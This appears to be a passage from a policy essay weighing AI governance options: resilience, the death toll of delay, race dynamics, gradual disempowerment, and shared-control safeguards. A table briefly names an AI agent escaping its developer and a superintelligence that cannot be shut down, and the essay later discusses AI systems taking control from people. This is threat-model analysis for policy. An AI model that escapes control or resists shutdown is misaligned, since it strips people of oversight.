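The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The essay argues that rival states can match the best models within months, so a ban on spreading dangerous capabilities gains little time and has to become ever stricter. A government might first license new models, then restrict open ones, and eventually control which research people may publish. The essay argues for putting the effort into defences instead, though it accepts that voluntary tests before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

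Resilience works best when a society can survive some failures and learn from them.

| Danger | What resilience can do | Could a single failure be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids | Fix software flaws, keep backups and manual controls | Rarely |
| Rapid job losses | Pay benefits, retrain workers, change taxes | No |
| An engineered pandemic | Screen orders for DNA, detect outbreaks early, make vaccines quickly | Possibly, if it spreads faster than the response |
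| An AI agent that escapes its developer | Cut off its access and repair the damage | Not while people can still shut it down |
| A superintelligence that nobody can shut down | Very little | Yes |

A defence that stops 99.9% of attacks still lets through about one in 1,000. That may be good enough for hospital computers, but not when a single failure would be catastrophic.

Slow institutions could plausibly delay even a superintelligence's effects on law or medicine, as Kapoor and colleagues might reply. But recursive self-improvement happens inside a company, which needs nobody else's permission to use its own models. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of self-improvement seriously and plan to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. This shows that the agents could not yet do open-ended research well, but it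 is little evidence of how long that will remain true.

Building resilience is partly a collective action problem too. A power company that secures its systems pays the whole cost, while every business on its network benefits. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, but people disagree about what to buy with it. More than 50 experts who spoke to ITPro could not agree on a definition of AI resilience (*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*).

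The main advantage of resilience is that a country can build it without the consent of China or anyone else. Having many overlapping rule-makers also helps, because one regulator may notice a danger that another missed. But neither approach can stop a single company from releasing a superintelligence.

### The price of waiting

Slowing AI could also lead to more deaths. In an endnote, Bostrom points out that anyone who cares about people alive today has a reason to hurry, because ageing and disease are killing them now. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, delaying it by a year would result in about 6 million more deaths.

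With roughly 8.2 billion people alive, that delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and thinks a year of safety research would remove a fifth of it, or one percentage point, should therefore accept the delay, while someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 should not.

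The harm to patients from slowing AI also depends on what holds up new treatments. Kapoor and colleagues note that clinical trials take years, and ask whether they could be faster. If there are already more promising drugs than hospitals can test, finding new ones a year later would do little harm. If each new drug goes straight into trials, its patients would wait an extra year. In either case, pacing AI development would do less harm than a complete halt, because scientists could keep using the models they already had.

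Delay can also increase the danger if some developers ignore it. Suppose a careful leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and could cut that to 8% with another year's work, while a careless rival has a 25% chance. Waiting reduces the overall risk only if the rival's chance of getting there first stays below about 12%. A partial slowdown can therefore be worse than none, which makes verification more important.

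### Losing influence one step at a time

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human labour. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour. If AI did most of that work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people.

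Each step could be sensible. A bank that has a person approve every loan loses customers to one whose AI decides in a second, so it automates too. A government that lets AI run its offices saves money, and one that refuses may fall behind others. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less, and AI profits could have the same effect elsewhere. In Carvalho's scenario, a small elite benefits from no longer needing the public. Kulveit and colleagues think even the elite could lose control to AI systems.

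People might not notice in time to stop it. Companies can spend their profits from AI on changing laws and public opinion, which makes the next step easier.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes many forces that speed up the process and none that slow it down. People organise against technologies that threaten them, and he expects serious social conflict before AI becomes that powerful. In 2026 the industry lost nearly every local vote on data centres in the United States, which gives him some support. But those voters still had wages, taxes and votes to bargain with. The disagreement is mostly about whether people will resist while they still have that leverage.

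This is a reason for more coordination. A bank that wants to keep people in charge can't afford to do it alone, but it could if the law required every bank to do the same.

### Matching safeguards to objections

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope, such as only the largest training runs | Wide surveillance and the loss of useful AI | The rules must reach further as training gets cheaper |
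| Sunset clauses | Emergency powers that become permanent | Lawmakers may renew them out of habit, or let them lapse too soon |
| Courts | Orders that are unlawful or punish political opponents | The United States and China have no court they both trust |
| Shared control | Capture by one government, and decisions made without other countries | An urgent order may come too late |

Shared control can take many forms. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance to work only with the permission of several independent parties. Suppose three bodies vote on whether inspectors may shut down a data centre. Each has a 10% chance of being controlled by someone who wants to misuse the power, and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency.

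| Approval needed | Chance that captured bodies can misuse the power | Chance of failing to act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Two out of three looks like a good compromise, but the figures hold only if the bodies fail independently. If one government appoints all three, the extra votes add little protection.

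These safeguards restrain an authority that might overreach, so they do little about gradual disempowerment, where the danger is that no authority does enough. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.
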